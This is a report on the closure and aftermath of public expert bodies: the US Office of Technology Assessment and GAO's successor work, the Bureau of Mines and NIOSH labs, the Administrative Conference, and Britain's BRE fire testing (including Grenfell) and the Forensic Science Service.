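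The Senate was less friendly to OTA. Connie Mack, who chaired the subcommittee that controlled its funding, had publicly vowed to abolish it. Ernest Hollings, a Democrat, and Ted Stevens, a Republican, proposed to fund OTA by taking 1 percent from the budgets of the other support agencies, and the Library objected again. The proposal failed in committee and then on the Senate floor. The Senate committee also opposed giving OTA's functions to CRS, because a merger "would substantially harm" CRS.

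Negotiators from both houses settled the matter on 27 July, as Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. Packard offered to accept the Senate's position. Fazio moved once more to fund OTA, but the motion failed on a tied vote.

OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Four days later President Clinton vetoed the spending bill for reasons unrelated to OTA, and he signed an identical one in November. OTA's last full budget was $21.3 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. It had 143 permanent posts and about 200 people in all. The larger figure probably includes temporary staff and contractors.

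### Where the people went

Mack's bill gave everyone on the staff 60 days' severance, and 17 people stayed on for a few months to close the office. In their last year the staff finished a record 61 reports, 26 of them full assessments, partly by cutting the scope of some and working very long hours on others.

OTA's managers wrote that staff had generally found good positions, though people who had worked until the last day tended to take longer to find them. There seems to be no published tally of where staff went, but a few careers are easy to follow. Peter Blair, an assistant director, was running a division of the National Academy of Sciences by 2006 and later wrote a history of OTA.

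The government made little effort to keep OTA's staff. Representative George Brown, a board member since 1975, complained that they had no civil service status and could not use the rules that helped other congressional employees move into federal jobs. Most of the individuals did well, but Congress lost the teams and the people who knew which of several hundred outside experts to call about a given subject.

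### What GAO adopted and changed

Congress turned first to the National Academies, the private scientific bodies that advise the government. Its requests to them rose from about 22 in a typical two-year Congress to 59 in 1997 and 1998, and returned to normal by 2002. CRS took on little of the work. In 1999 it spread most of its science specialists among units for subjects such as energy and health. Blair thought this diluted CRS's scientific capability, while CRS's managers thought it improved the analysis.

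GAO began with a trial in 2001, when Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on one technology assessment. Three senators asked it to study technologies for border control, and GAO chose biometrics, which identify people by physical features such as fingerprints. GAO followed its normal audit procedures but, like OTA, also consulted outsiders, getting advice from 35 experts through two meetings that the National Academies convened for it. The report came out in November 2002.

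For years GAO produced very few other assessments. It published one in 2004 and one in 2005, then none until 2010, and none between 2011 and 2015. Money was part of the reason. In 2007 the spending committees agreed to fund a permanent technology assessment function at GAO, with a starting budget far below OTA's (American Institute of Physics [AIP], 2007). Congress provided $2.5 million. By April 2020 GAO had published 16 technology assessments in 18 years.

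In January 2019, at Congress's urging, GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The team began with 49 people, and GAO planned to expand it to 70 within the year and eventually to as many as 140. The team also audits federal science programmes and writes engineering guides, so its headcount overstates the number of people who write assessments.

GAO's output rose sharply, and in September 2025 it told Duffany that it had published close to 40 assessments since 2019, or about six a year. It had also added two-page explainers called Spotlights and a report on emerging trends that it planned to issue every year. The short formats are a sensible answer to the old complaint about slowness. Critics also used to object that GAO's assessments offered few policy options, but its December 2019 report on machine learning in drug development included some.

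Congress also paid for a report by the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that studies how government works. The academy reported in October 2019 that Congress needed more scientific expertise and was losing the ability to use it. Committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015. The number of hearings, where members and their aides learn much of what they know about a subject, fell by 63 percent over roughly the same period.

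The panel recommended a stronger GAO team with procedures better suited to technology assessment, faster help from CRS, and a new congressional science adviser who would help committees recruit specialists. It assumed Congress had already chosen GAO, so it did not evaluate a revival of OTA or compare the two agencies, although people sometimes cite the panel in support of GAO over OTA.

### The reports on the shelf

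OTA's reports are better preserved than anything else it left. The closing team put all 755 on CD-ROM, gave complete sets to four university and military libraries, and sent OTA's records to the National Archives. It also arranged for three institutions to put recent reports online, including Princeton University, whose site became a standard place to find the whole collection. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, keeps another archive. Its *A New Push for the Office of Technology Assessment* (2010) describes that archive as comprehensive, and the group was still maintaining it in 2026, according to its *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*.

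Few closed offices have left such a complete published record, and it cost very little. But Congress had mostly used OTA by talking to its staff. A committee aide in 1999 could read what OTA had concluded about nuclear waste but could not call the authors to ask whether a new bill changed those conclusions. Some of the reports have also become outdated. OTA's 1995 study of wireless networks is now mainly of interest to historians, though its work on how institutions resist new technology may still be useful.

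### Who gets to ask

OTA's closure reduced members' control over the studies more than it reduced Congress's access to information. GAO already had its own strong legal right to see federal records, and it still has that right.

The act that created OTA specified who could request an assessment and gave a balanced board of members of Congress the power to approve it. Congress has never given GAO statutory authority to conduct technology assessments. Instead, Congress has directed the work through the reports that accompany spending bills, which can change every year and in some years have not mentioned the subject. In 2004 a Senate committee limited GAO to assessments that the leaders of both houses supported, which would have made it hard for a single committee to get an awkward question assessed.

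The National Academies give Congress even less control. A study that Congress orders from them usually needs a contract with an executive agency, which Blair said often takes six to nine months to arrange. The study then takes about 18 months on average. Members who had objected to OTA's pace were turning to a slower process that also depended on the executive agencies they had wanted to be independent of in 1972.

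### Is GAO's version good enough?

GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Duffany that the agency's products and services can "meet almost any congressional S&T need". He has a reasonable case. GAO has a strong reputation and an existing team, and it now publishes regularly, while a revived OTA would need years to hire staff and earn trust. A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center also called Congress one of the most advised bodies in the world and identified the main problem as how much advice its members and staff can absorb. If that is right, a second source of long reports would not help much.

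Sceptics answer that GAO does a different kind of work from OTA's. Two advocacy groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, asked in 2019 whether an organisation of auditors could adapt to questions about values and the distant future. Auditors check whether a programme did what the law required, whereas OTA often studied technologies that no programme or law yet covered. This difference should shrink as GAO hires scientists and gains experience, and its more recent assessments suggest that it has shrunk.

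The difference in legal protection has not shrunk. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 percent cut to GAO, according to *OTA*, a page by the advocacy group CSRL. GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that he would have to lose 63 percent of the staff. He would move people from work requested by committees to work required by law, stop all technical assistance to Congress, and "curtail investment in our science and technology capabilities." Congress did not make the cut, but Dodaro's list shows that technology assessment, which has no statute of its own, gives way in a crisis to work that does.

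The reports from GAO's team are a fair replacement for many of OTA's, but the team lacks OTA's politically balanced board and exists only as long as GAO can afford it. GAO set it up 24 years after OTA closed, and nobody has measured the effects of that gap. OTA's supporters cite its review of a plan to buy computers for the Social Security Administration, which they credit with saving more than $350 million. That would have paid for OTA for about 16 years, but the figure comes from people who were arguing for its budget.

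### Attempts to bring OTA back

Congress defunded both OTA and the Administrative Conference in 1995. It revived the Conference in 2009 with a single appropriation, and OTA's supporters have tried repeatedly to get one for OTA.

| Year | Proposal | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, 2003 | Bills from Representative Rush Holt, a physicist | $20 million a year | Died in committee |
| 2007 | Part of an energy bill from Senator Chuck Hagel | $25 million a year | Died in committee |
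| 2011, 2014 | Holt's amendments to spending bills | $2.5 million | House rejected both |
| 2016 | Amendment from Representative Mark Takano | $2.5 million | House rejected it, 179 to 223 |
| 2017, 2018 | Takano's further amendments | $2.5 million in 2017 | House rejected both |
| 2019 | House committee's spending bill | $6 million | Final act left it out |
| 2025 | Letter from 34 House Democrats | $6 million | No money followed |

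The sums became much smaller. OTA's last full budget was worth about $33 million in 2019 dollars, so $6 million would have paid for less than a fifth of the old office. Several of the amendments took the money from the upkeep of the Capitol or from a fund for historic buildings, and so drew the same kind of opposition as Houghton's plan had in 1995.

GAO's progress also weakened the case for reviving OTA each time. Behrens (2019), in *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*, reported that the House committee approved the $6 million while GAO was building its new team. A member who doubted that Congress needed both could point out that it was already paying for one. Takano, Beyer, Casten and colleagues (2025), in *FY26 OTA Final Letter*, conceded that GAO and CRS had improved but argued that significant gaps remained.

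Partisanship mattered too. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, a journal of science and politics, attributed Republican opposition mainly to a belief that OTA was biased. In 2019 Takano introduced a separate bill to reform OTA and rename it the Congressional Office of Technology. Duffany counted 50 Democrats and one Republican among its cosponsors. A reintroduced version had 31 cosponsors, and the next had 11. Republican Senator Thom Tillis sponsored companion bills, but his staff said in 2025 that he did not plan another.

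Interest in a new office revived in the autumn of 2026, mainly because of AI. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, and Tudor (2026), in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, both argue for one. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) argues that Congress shouldn't have to rely on technology companies to explain the risks of their own products. Mosher made the same complaint about executive agencies in 1972.

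On 29 October Takano introduced a new version of the reform bill with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, according to the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). Obernolte also sponsored the bill to put the government's AI testing centre into statute.

The new bill is meant to address the old criticisms. It would require the office to answer questions within two weeks and to coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating their work, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). Scientists and engineers could join for up to a year while on leave from universities or companies.

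Each of these remedies has a drawback. An office that answers questions in two weeks does work similar to what CRS ordinarily does, so critics could again call it duplicative. Staff on one-year leave bring fresh knowledge but take it with them when they go, and they may have to assess the industry they are about to rejoin. The office would need a core of permanent staff to preserve what it had learned.

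A new OTA would also need members of Congress to use it regularly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that the office will last if members bring it their questions early and keep coming back. OTA's history supports this. In 1995, almost all the members on its board, who knew it best, defended it, but the board had only a dozen seats. The 2019 version of the bill would have let any member request a study, which would spread the benefit more widely but probably produce far more requests than a small staff could handle.

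The 2026 bill specifies no funding. Its sponsors introduced it about two months before the Congress ends in January 2027, and it will lapse then unless both houses pass it.

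## 1995 to 2025: The Bureau of Mines divided and the Administrative Conference suspended

The budget negotiations that ended the Office of Technology Assessment also closed two other federal bodies. The Bureau of Mines, a research agency in the Interior Department with roughly 1,800 staff, shut in early 1996, and other agencies took over parts of its work. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advised agencies on their own procedures and never had more than about 20 staff, closed in October 1995 and reopened in 2010.

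In both cases, work tended to survive if it had an identifiable user and another agency was willing to take it over. General research capacity mostly disappeared. There are several exceptions, some of them large.

### Where the Bureau's work went

Congress created the Bureau in 1910 to improve how the country extracted and processed minerals, and to collect statistics about them. Its laboratories also worked on miners' health and safety. *Update on the continuing functions of the former US Bureau of Mines* (Murphy, 1997) traced what happened to each part.

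| Work | Where it went |
|---|---|
| Mine health and safety research, Pittsburgh and Spokane | Energy Department for an interim period, then the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) |
| Minerals statistics | US Geological Survey |
| Helium programme | Bureau of Land Management, pending privatisation |
| Mineral assessments of land in Alaska | Bureau of Land Management |
| Materials research, Albany, Oregon | Energy Department |
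| Environmental research, Pittsburgh | Energy Department |
| Maps of coal and other mines | Office of Surface Mining |
| Research centres in Denver, Minneapolis, Reno, Rolla, Salt Lake City and Tuscaloosa | Closed |
| Policy and regulatory analysis, Washington | Closed |

About 600 Bureau of Mines employees at five locations moved to other agencies, and about 1,200 lost their jobs. The U.S. Department of the Interior put the dismissals at 1,000, and the difference may be people who retired or resigned first. Congress set aside $64 million to close the Bureau, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. That was three times the last annual budget of the Office of Technology Assessment.

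The Bureau's publications survived, but in several places. USGS's *How can I find U.S. Bureau of Mines publications?* sends readers to the Geological Survey's own database, the National Archives, and a technical reports library whose collection runs from 1910 to 1996. A mining engineer can find most of the research this way, but must already know that the Bureau existed.

### Counting minerals

The Geological Survey took over the Bureau's commodity specialists, its experts on foreign mining, and the statisticians who collected and published the data. The Washington analysts who studied economic and regulatory questions did not transfer because their division closed, so the government lost many of the people who worked out what the data meant for policy.

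The statistics proved more important than they had seemed in 1996. In December 2017 President Trump ordered the Interior Department to list minerals that the economy and the armed forces needed but whose supply was vulnerable. The Survey's minerals staff already tracked production and imports, and the department published a list of 35 minerals the following May. In the Energy Act of 2020, Congress required the department to update the list regularly.

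The Bureau of Mines' statistics survived its closure because companies and other agencies already wanted them every year. Nobody could have foreseen then that they would later be used in critical-minerals policy. If the series had stopped, a later government could have hired new statisticians but would have struggled to reconstruct two decades of missing figures.

### The mine safety laboratories in 2025

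The Pittsburgh and Spokane laboratories, which study problems such as ventilation, dust and explosions, spent almost three decades inside NIOSH, part of the health department. Regulators have changed safety standards because of their research, although the laboratories don't write the rules.

At the end of March 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, ordered most of NIOSH's staff dismissed. *Mass Firings in Spokane and Beyond* (2025), from Senator Patty Murray's office, put the total at about 900 of 1,100 employees, including 90 in scientific positions at Spokane.

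A coal miner named Harry Wiley sued the department and won, according to The Jackpot's *A Coal Miner's Daughter Takes on DOGE to Protect Miners' Health*. The first staff to get their jobs back were those whose work had an immediate user, including those who screen miners for lung disease and those who certify respirators. By late May the department had reinstated 328 people. But more than 140 employees who researched mine safety in Pittsburgh and Spokane were still due to lose their jobs, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

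The department's June budget request would have cut NIOSH by 80 percent but kept mining research at $66.5 million, the same as the year before, according to Safety+Health's *More details emerge on steep proposed cuts to NIOSH budget* (2025). The department made this request while its mining researchers were at home under layoff notice. They were still drawing salaries because a lawsuit had stopped the department from completing the layoffs.

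In January 2026 the department withdrew the notices without explanation. *Federal mine safety staffers head back to work* (Northey, 2026) reported that more than 170 mine safety staff were getting their jobs back. About 100 of them worked in Pittsburgh, according to The Keystone's *After a year of uncertainty* (2026). Members of Congress from both parties had pressed for the reinstatements, as had Pennsylvania's environment secretary, whose department trains mine rescue teams with the Pittsburgh researchers.

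Brad Seymour, a mining engineer and union steward in Spokane, told The Spokesman-Review that roughly a quarter of the mining research division there had retired or taken other jobs (*After 9 months of uncertainty*, 2026). Many of the younger researchers had gone to private companies, and mining companies pay far more than NIOSH does at the start of a career. A second Spokane division, which studies dangers to firefighters and fishing crews, had lost about half its people, including its director and deputy director. These losses cast doubt on a department spokeswoman's statement that critical public health functions "remain intact and effective".

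Jerry Poplin, a senior scientist who left for a university after six months of waiting, said that important equipment had gone without maintenance and that outside partners had lost trust in the government. Supervisors had told staff that they could not freely fill the vacancies. These estimates come from union officials and a former manager. The department did not answer the newspaper's questions about how it would continue the departed researchers' work.

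Nobody in Spokane had lost their salary, but nine months of uncertainty drove out a quarter of a specialist team. Reinstatement could not bring back people who had found better jobs.

Congress responded in its 2026 spending act by giving NIOSH $366.8 million, slightly more than before. The act also used unusually specific wording to protect programmes in seven states, including Pennsylvania and Washington, and the staff "in place on March 30, 2025", the day before the notices went out.

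In April 2026 the department proposed merging NIOSH into a new National Center for Chemicals and Toxins. According to Safety+Health's *Department of Health and Human Services proposes trimming NIOSH programs* (2026), the new centre would keep mining research, respirator approval and a registry of firefighters with cancer. These programs have easily identified users. The plan would end most of NIOSH's other work, including its $120.5 million national research agenda and another $115.1 million of general safety research.

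Users outside government objected to cuts on this scale. The International Safety Equipment Association had already defended NIOSH's budget in March in its *FY27 NIOSH Funding Request Letter to OMB and HHS* (2026), listing the mining programme first. In June a House committee approved $311.2 million for NIOSH, compared with the $92.2 million requested, according to Safety+Health's *House Appropriations Committee approves bill that would cut safety agency budgets* (2026). The committee kept the research agenda but halved the general research line.

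### What the Administrative Conference did

The Administrative Conference studied how federal agencies write rules, hold hearings and settle disputes. Its expertise was legal rather than scientific.

By law, the Conference has between 75 and 101 members. Most are officials from other agencies, and the rest are private lawyers, professors and other specialists who donate their time. *Statement of Jeffrey S. Lubbers* (2010) describes how the Conference worked before 1995, when Lubbers was its research director. The staff chose a problem and recruited a law professor to study it for a small fee. Professors accepted because the Conference could get them interviews with officials who might otherwise have refused. A committee turned the study into a draft recommendation, and the full membership debated and voted on it. A staff lawyer then tried to persuade agencies or Congress to adopt the recommendation,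 since the Conference had no power to impose it.

The Conference had adopted about 200 recommendations by 1995, and the government put more than two-thirds of them at least partly into effect. Opponents of an agency decision used to race each other to file appeals, because the first filing could determine which court heard the case. Congress ended most of these races in 1988 by enacting one of the Conference's recommendations.

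Jensen (2015), in *An Informal Legislative History of the Reauthorization of the Administrative Conference*, finds no definitive reason why Congress stopped funding the Conference. Few members of Congress knew what it did, and its proposal for periodic reviews of administrative law judges had caused an uproar. Senator Richard Shelby, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for its budget, called its work "redundant" and said others could do it, which was also the main argument against OTA. He later sponsored an amendment to give it $1.8 million, which the Senate adopted. But the House had voted to fund only its closure, and the final bill provided $600,000 for that.

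### Fifteen years on paper

According to Pritzker's *Administrative Conference of the United States Historical Supplement* (2015), the Conference stopped work on 31 October 1995. The staff lost their jobs and hurriedly gave away the archives. Some of the computers went to a new commission on bankruptcy law.

Congress never repealed the Conference's statute, and some legislators seem to have forgotten that it had closed. For more than a decade they kept introducing bills that would have given it new duties.

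People and organizations outside the Conference preserved much of its expertise. Lubbers took a post at American University, advised the House committee that oversaw the Conference's statute, and kept old Conference files in his basement for 14 years. The American Bar Association took over the Conference's *Federal Administrative Procedure Sourcebook*, a reference guide that Jensen and other committee staff used long after the Conference closed. Most of the Conference's members had never worked for it full-time, so they kept working as professors, lawyers and officials.

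The Administrative Conference's access to agencies was lost when it was suspended. In 2005 a House committee began a large study of administrative law with help from the Congressional Research Service. The committee produced a 1,436-page report and commissioned three university studies, one of them on how agencies choose and use scientific advisers. Several agencies were reluctant to take part in that study. The leading Republican and Democrat on the relevant subcommittee wrote asking them to cooperate, but the agencies still hesitated, and the researchers never finished. The Conference had found such studies easier because many of its members came from the agencies it was studying.

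Replacing the Conference could also be expensive. Congress spent $8.5 million on a National Academies study of one part of the Social Security system. Lubbers, who sat on the study's committee, thought the Conference could have produced a study almost as good for 2 percent of that amount. He was not a neutral judge, and about half the money paid for a national survey that the Conference could not have afforded.

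### Starting again

Chris Cannon, a Utah Republican whose brother had been a Conference member, took over the House subcommittee in 2003 and made reviving the Conference a priority. In 2004 he persuaded Supreme Court justices Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer to testify for it together. Scalia had once chaired the Conference, and Breyer had taken part in its work for over a decade. Congress reauthorised the Conference that October and again in 2008, each time approving future spending but not providing any money.

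The first $1.5 million came in March 2009, but the Conference could not begin operating without a chair. The Senate confirmed one, the law professor Paul Verkuil, in March 2010.

Verkuil (2010), in *Statement of Paul R. Verkuil*, gave Congress a progress report that May. He was the Conference's only employee, working in space borrowed from the Federal Trade Commission with a few consultants and a former Conference lawyer on loan from another agency. He had to set up a budget, revise the bylaws and conflict-of-interest procedures, work out which agencies were entitled to seats, recruit members and recover the archives. Lubbers returned as a consultant and promised to bring back the files from his basement.

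The practical work of rebuilding the Conference took much less time than the politics. The Conference held its first full meeting in December 2010 and adopted a recommendation there, eight months after Verkuil took office but 21 months after it received funding and more than six years after the first reauthorisation.

The Conference resumed work quickly because most of its experts had never been on its payroll. They had kept up with the subject in other jobs, and the Conference only had to bring them together again. It also had no equipment to repair. A laboratory would have found it much harder to reopen after 15 years.

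Even so, some work had stopped. In 1995 a Conference committee concluded that a law requiring agencies' boards to meet in public was making their decisions less open, because members settled matters beforehand or voted on paper. The committee proposed a trial of more flexible rules, but the Conference closed before it could act on the proposal. In 2010 Verkuil suggested that somebody look at the problem again.

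### Users, hosts and exceptions

The mining industry, which used the Bureau of Mines' work, campaigned strongly to save the agency but lost, according to The Northern Miner's *U.S. Bureau of Mines axed*. Six research centres closed despite this support, while the laboratories that survived all had another agency to take them over.

A laboratory could survive even without an obvious group of users if another agency was willing to host it. The Albany laboratory did general materials research, much like some of the centres that closed, and miners and their unions had no particular reason to defend it, but the Energy Department took it over.

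But a duty that is central to a small body can easily become a minor one when a larger agency takes it over. When the Conference closed, an executive order reassigned some of its work on helping agencies settle disputes without going to court. Verkuil thought that this work then received less attention, and he suspected that one result was a decline in negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency drafts a rule together with the people it will affect. Verkuil had an interest in showing that the Conference was needed, though, and agencies may have had other reasons to give up negotiated rulemaking, which is slow.

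The Conference is the hardest case to fit the pattern. It did general research, no other agency took in most of its work, and few voters had heard of it, yet it came back. In *The Administrative Conference at Fifty*, Vladeck credits the persistence of its supporters, who were few but included two Supreme Court justices from opposite wings, the country's main lawyers' association and the staff of the committee that oversaw its statute. OTA also had loyal supporters and a surviving statute, but many Republicans thought it was biased. The Conference had prominent defenders in both parties, and the Conference's first new appropriation was about 7 percent of OTA's last full budget.

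## 1997 to 2026: Britain sells or closes public testing and audit bodies

British governments sold the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which tested how buildings burn, in 1997. They closed the Forensic Science Service (FSS), which examined evidence for the police, in 2012, and the Audit Commission, which organised audits of councils' accounts, in 2015. They did this largely because they expected private firms to do the same work at lower cost. Private firms took over most of the routine tests and audits without much trouble. But the state had also relied on these bodies to warn it of problems across a whole field, and afterwards nobody was clearly responsible for doing so. The damage took between five and twenty years to become obvious.

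### BRE before the sale

The government founded BRE in 1921 and owned it for 76 years. Its fire scientists set light to sections of wall, investigated real fires and advised the department in charge of building rules. (That department, now the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, has changed its name six times since 1997.)

Much of the advice went into Approved Document B, the official guidance on fire safety. For the outside of tall buildings, the guidance relied on a rating called Class 0, which a product could earn in small laboratory tests of how its surface reacted to flame. Combustible products could still earn Class 0, including panels with a thin aluminium skin and a solid plastic core.

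The fullest history of BRE's fire work comes from the public inquiry into the fire that killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, on 14 June 2017. A refurbishment had covered the building in combustible panels and insulation. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) began its history of cladding fires with one at Knowsley Heights, an eleven-storey block near Liverpool, in April 1991, when BRE still belonged to the government.

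Flames climbed one side of Knowsley Heights from the ground to the roof, though nobody died. BRE's investigators cited the lack of barriers in the gap behind the cladding but did not mention that the plastic cladding could burn. The Inquiry thought they had probably taken Class 0 to mean non-combustible, a mistake that BRE repeated for years. The department's press office wanted officials to "play down the issue of the fire".

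BRE also did good work in this period that had little effect. In 1994 it published the results of ten large tests by Raymond Connolly, one of its scientists, on a rig nine metres high. He chose types of cladding then in use on buildings. In one test, flames on a Class 0 plastic sheet reached roof level 15 minutes after the fire was lit. Connolly concluded that small tests could not show how a whole wall would behave, but the department left Class 0 in the guidance. Connolly saw no urgency, because he expected the rules to change once BRE had developed a standard large test.

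### BRE after the sale

A non-profit foundation bought BRE in 1997, so BRE had no shareholders pressing for dividends, but it needed customers. The department now bought research from it under contract, councils hired it to investigate particular fires, and manufacturers paid it to test their products.

In June 1999 a fire spread up the outside of Garnock Court, a Scottish tower block, and one resident died. North Ayrshire Council hired BRE, which told it in a confidential report that the panels fell far short of Class 0. BRE's report to the department on the same fire reused most of that text but left out every reference to Class 0. The Inquiry concluded that somebody had probably removed the references deliberately, but could not establish who or why.

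Brian Martin, one of the Garnock Court investigators, was working half-time for BRE and half-time for the department, an arrangement that lasted nine years. He had been a building control officer, checking building work against the rules, and had no qualification in fire engineering. He joined the department full-time in 2008 and was in day-to-day charge of the fire guidance until after Grenfell.

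The fire also prompted an inquiry by MPs, who recommended in December 1999 that cladding should either be entirely non-combustible or pass BRE's full-scale test. The department added the test to its guidance as an alternative to Class 0, so a manufacturer with a Class 0 certificate could skip it.

In 2001, BRE ran its most important test for the department, on a wall with aluminium panels that had a polyethylene core, the same general type that later covered Grenfell Tower. The fire passed the test's temperature limit within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the rig, and staff put the fire out. In the same programme, BRE checked eleven products that manufacturers sold as Class 0, and seven did not achieve that rating.

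The test shocked Sarah Colwell, who ran the project. She and her manager, Debbie Smith, understood that such panels should not be used on tall buildings. But BRE reported only that the panel had achieved Class 0 while performing very badly in other tests, and that this might need further consideration. BRE thought it should present the data and leave the department to decide what they meant. Anthony Burd, the official who received the report, thought BRE should have explained the data's significance to him.

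The department neither published the results nor warned the industry. In June 2017, days after the Grenfell fire, Smith and Martin attended a meeting to advise the government on whether the tower's cladding had been suitable, but neither mentioned the 2001 test. The Inquiry found that the results, once shelved, "had subsequently been entirely forgotten". Both had worked on the project and the report still existed, so neither staff turnover nor a lost file explains this.

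### Fifteen minutes a fire

The department also paid BRE to watch for fires that might reveal faults in the building rules. The budget stayed at about £100,000 a year from 2006 to 2017, while costs rose. BRE typically wrote up a few hundred fires a year, mostly from news stories, and the contract allowed roughly 15 minutes for each. In 2010 a fire spread up the cladding of Sudbury House, a London tower block with the same type of panel as Grenfell. BRE did not visit, and its summary did not mention the cladding, although a YouTube video showed the flames climbing the building.

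In July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London block, killed six people. BRE began an investigation, but 25 days after the fire Martin told BRE that any further visits would need other funding. He later explained that the police and the fire brigade were already investigating and that he was worried about using up the department's budget on one incident. David Crowder, a BRE investigator, was disappointed and wanted to find out why the fire had spread downwards. BRE did not object in writing.

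From late 2012 the department told BRE not to volunteer policy recommendations under the monitoring contract. Crowder attributed the change to the government's wish to cut regulation. BRE could still report on fires, but it could suggest rule changes only if officials asked, and as far as the Inquiry could tell, they never did.

BRE's relations with manufacturers were another problem. In May 2014 it tested a wall with insulation from Celotex, which later supplied most of Grenfell Tower's insulation. The wall also contained fire-resistant boards, placed where they would help it pass. BRE knew about the boards but left them out of its report, and Celotex used the result to market the insulation for tall buildings. Senior BRE staff also advised Kingspan, a rival manufacturer, on how to meet the test's requirements.

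### Was privatisation to blame?

The Inquiry found serious faults in BRE's cladding work dating from 1991, six years before the sale. BRE's confusion about Class 0, its superficial fire reports and its failure to press the department all began while it was publicly owned. The Inquiry tied privatisation most directly to its criticism of the department, which asked for narrower advice after 1997 and so "deprived itself of the full benefit of BRE's advice and experience".

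The Inquiry also found that BRE had put its commercial interests ahead of rigour. Selling the laboratory probably made this more likely, because BRE then depended more on keeping its customers. But Local Authority Building Control, which councils' own building control departments set up, had a similar fault. It issued misleading certificates for Celotex's and Kingspan's insulation, using wording the manufacturers suggested. Public ownership is therefore a weak safeguard if a body earns its money or reputation by pleasing the companies it checks.

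Several other causes had little to do with BRE's ownership. Arconic, which made Grenfell Tower's panels, concealed test results from its customers. Ministers' enthusiasm for deregulation after 2010 discouraged officials from tightening the guidance. Senior officials failed to supervise Martin. The Inquiry called it a serious failure to leave such important work with "one relatively junior official".

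The privatised BRE still had the skill to discover the danger, and did so in a 2001 test, sixteen years before the Grenfell fire. It also turned its large-scale test into a British Standard. After the sale, the department needed somebody who could read a report like the one on the 2001 test, recognise an emergency and insist on action. The American government needed the same kind of in-house expert to oversee its contract laboratories. In Britain, very few officials did this job, and one of them had recently helped write the contractor's reports.

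The consequences became plain to the public 20 years after the sale, and the Inquiry published its findings seven years after that. People in the field had warnings much earlier, in 1999, 2001 and 2009.

The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post privatisation failings* describes two of the Inquiry's main proposals: a single construction regulator, and a chief construction adviser with enough money and staff to advise the government on the whole industry. The adviser would give ministers back some in-house expertise. The article suggests that the old BRE might have been equipped to do much of the regulator's work.

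The government replied in February 2025, accepting most of the Inquiry's recommendations in full and the rest in principle. It agreed to create the single regulator but refused to let it test and certify products, arguing that selling certificates would give the regulator a conflict of interest. Later that year it appointed Thouria Istephan, a member of the Inquiry's panel, as interim chief construction adviser. In January 2026 it moved the existing Building Safety Regulator into a separate body as a step towards the single regulator. Independent laboratories still test products, and the government is relying on closer supervision to make sure they test honestly.

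### Closing the Forensic Science Service

The Forensic Science Service (FSS) analysed DNA, fibres, drugs and weapons for police forces in England and Wales. It also did research, and in 1995 it set up the world's first national DNA database. By 2010 it was a government-owned company with about 1,600 staff, competing with private laboratories for police contracts.

In December 2010 the government announced that it would wind down the Forensic Science Service (FSS) by March 2012. Its stated reasons, according to Chemistry World, were that the FSS was losing £2 million a month and that the market for forensic services was likely to shrink. Ministers could reasonably object to taxpayers covering losses of £24 million a year when other laboratories wanted the work.

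The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee disputed the second reason. UK Parliament's *MPs criticise government plans for Forensic Science Service closure* (2011) reports the committee's finding that police forces were themselves shrinking the market by moving tests into their own laboratories. Andrew Miller, who chaired the committee, called this "the elephant in the room" in Channel 4's *Forensics closure a significant risk say MPs*. Many police laboratories lacked the accreditation that the FSS and the private companies had. A police force that stopped sending samples to the FSS would save money in its own budget but add to the FSS's losses, which appeared elsewhere in the government's accounts.

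The committee wanted at least six more months for the transition, but the government kept to its closing date. The committee also complained that the government had hardly considered the effect on research. The minister first replied that the committee had misstated several significant points. In October 2011 the government accepted some of the committee's recommendations, including keeping the FSS's archive running and not transferring work to unaccredited providers, according to UK Parliament's *Government publishes response to Committee's Forensic Science Service Report* (2011).

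### Where the scientists, cases and files went

Private laboratories took over most of the casework, and police forces took some of it in-house. Some scientists moved with the work, while others retired or left forensic science. There seems to be no complete public count of where they went. Sue Ferns, an official of Prospect, the union that represented FSS scientists, wrote in *A lost generation of forensic scientists affects the service* (2013) that the closure had "hollowed out" the country's forensic expertise. Ferns had an obvious interest in the question, but the committee also warned that July of risks to the justice system unless the government produced a proper strategy for forensic science (UK Parliament, *Forensic science changes could jeopardise criminal justice system*, 2013).

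The archive is the most successful part of the closure. A small government-owned company in Birmingham kept the FSS's case files and samples, and detectives and appeal lawyers can still request them. But the archive holds little from after 2012. Police forces and private laboratories keep their own material, so anyone who reopens a case from 2014 may have to work out which laboratory handled it and whether that laboratory still exists.

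Private laboratories were good at high-volume work such as DNA profiling, where a police force can specify the test and compare prices. They could also be better than the FSS at difficult cases. In the Damilola Taylor and Stephen Lawrence murder cases, private scientists found blood on suspects' belongings that the FSS had missed. This is strong evidence that public ownership did not guarantee quality.

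Companies had less reason than the FSS to pay for general research or maintain rare specialisms. A police force might need an expert in an unusual fibre only once in several years, and no single contract would cover the expert's salary between cases. The FSS had been able to spread such costs over the whole country.

The most visible failures came five and six years after the closure. In 2017 the police revealed that staff at Randox Testing Services, a private laboratory in Manchester, were suspected of manipulating data, which cast doubt on about 10,000 toxicology results, many of them in drug-driving cases. In January 2018 another supplier, Key Forensic Services, went into administration, a form of insolvency, and police forces had to fund it so that it could finish their cases.

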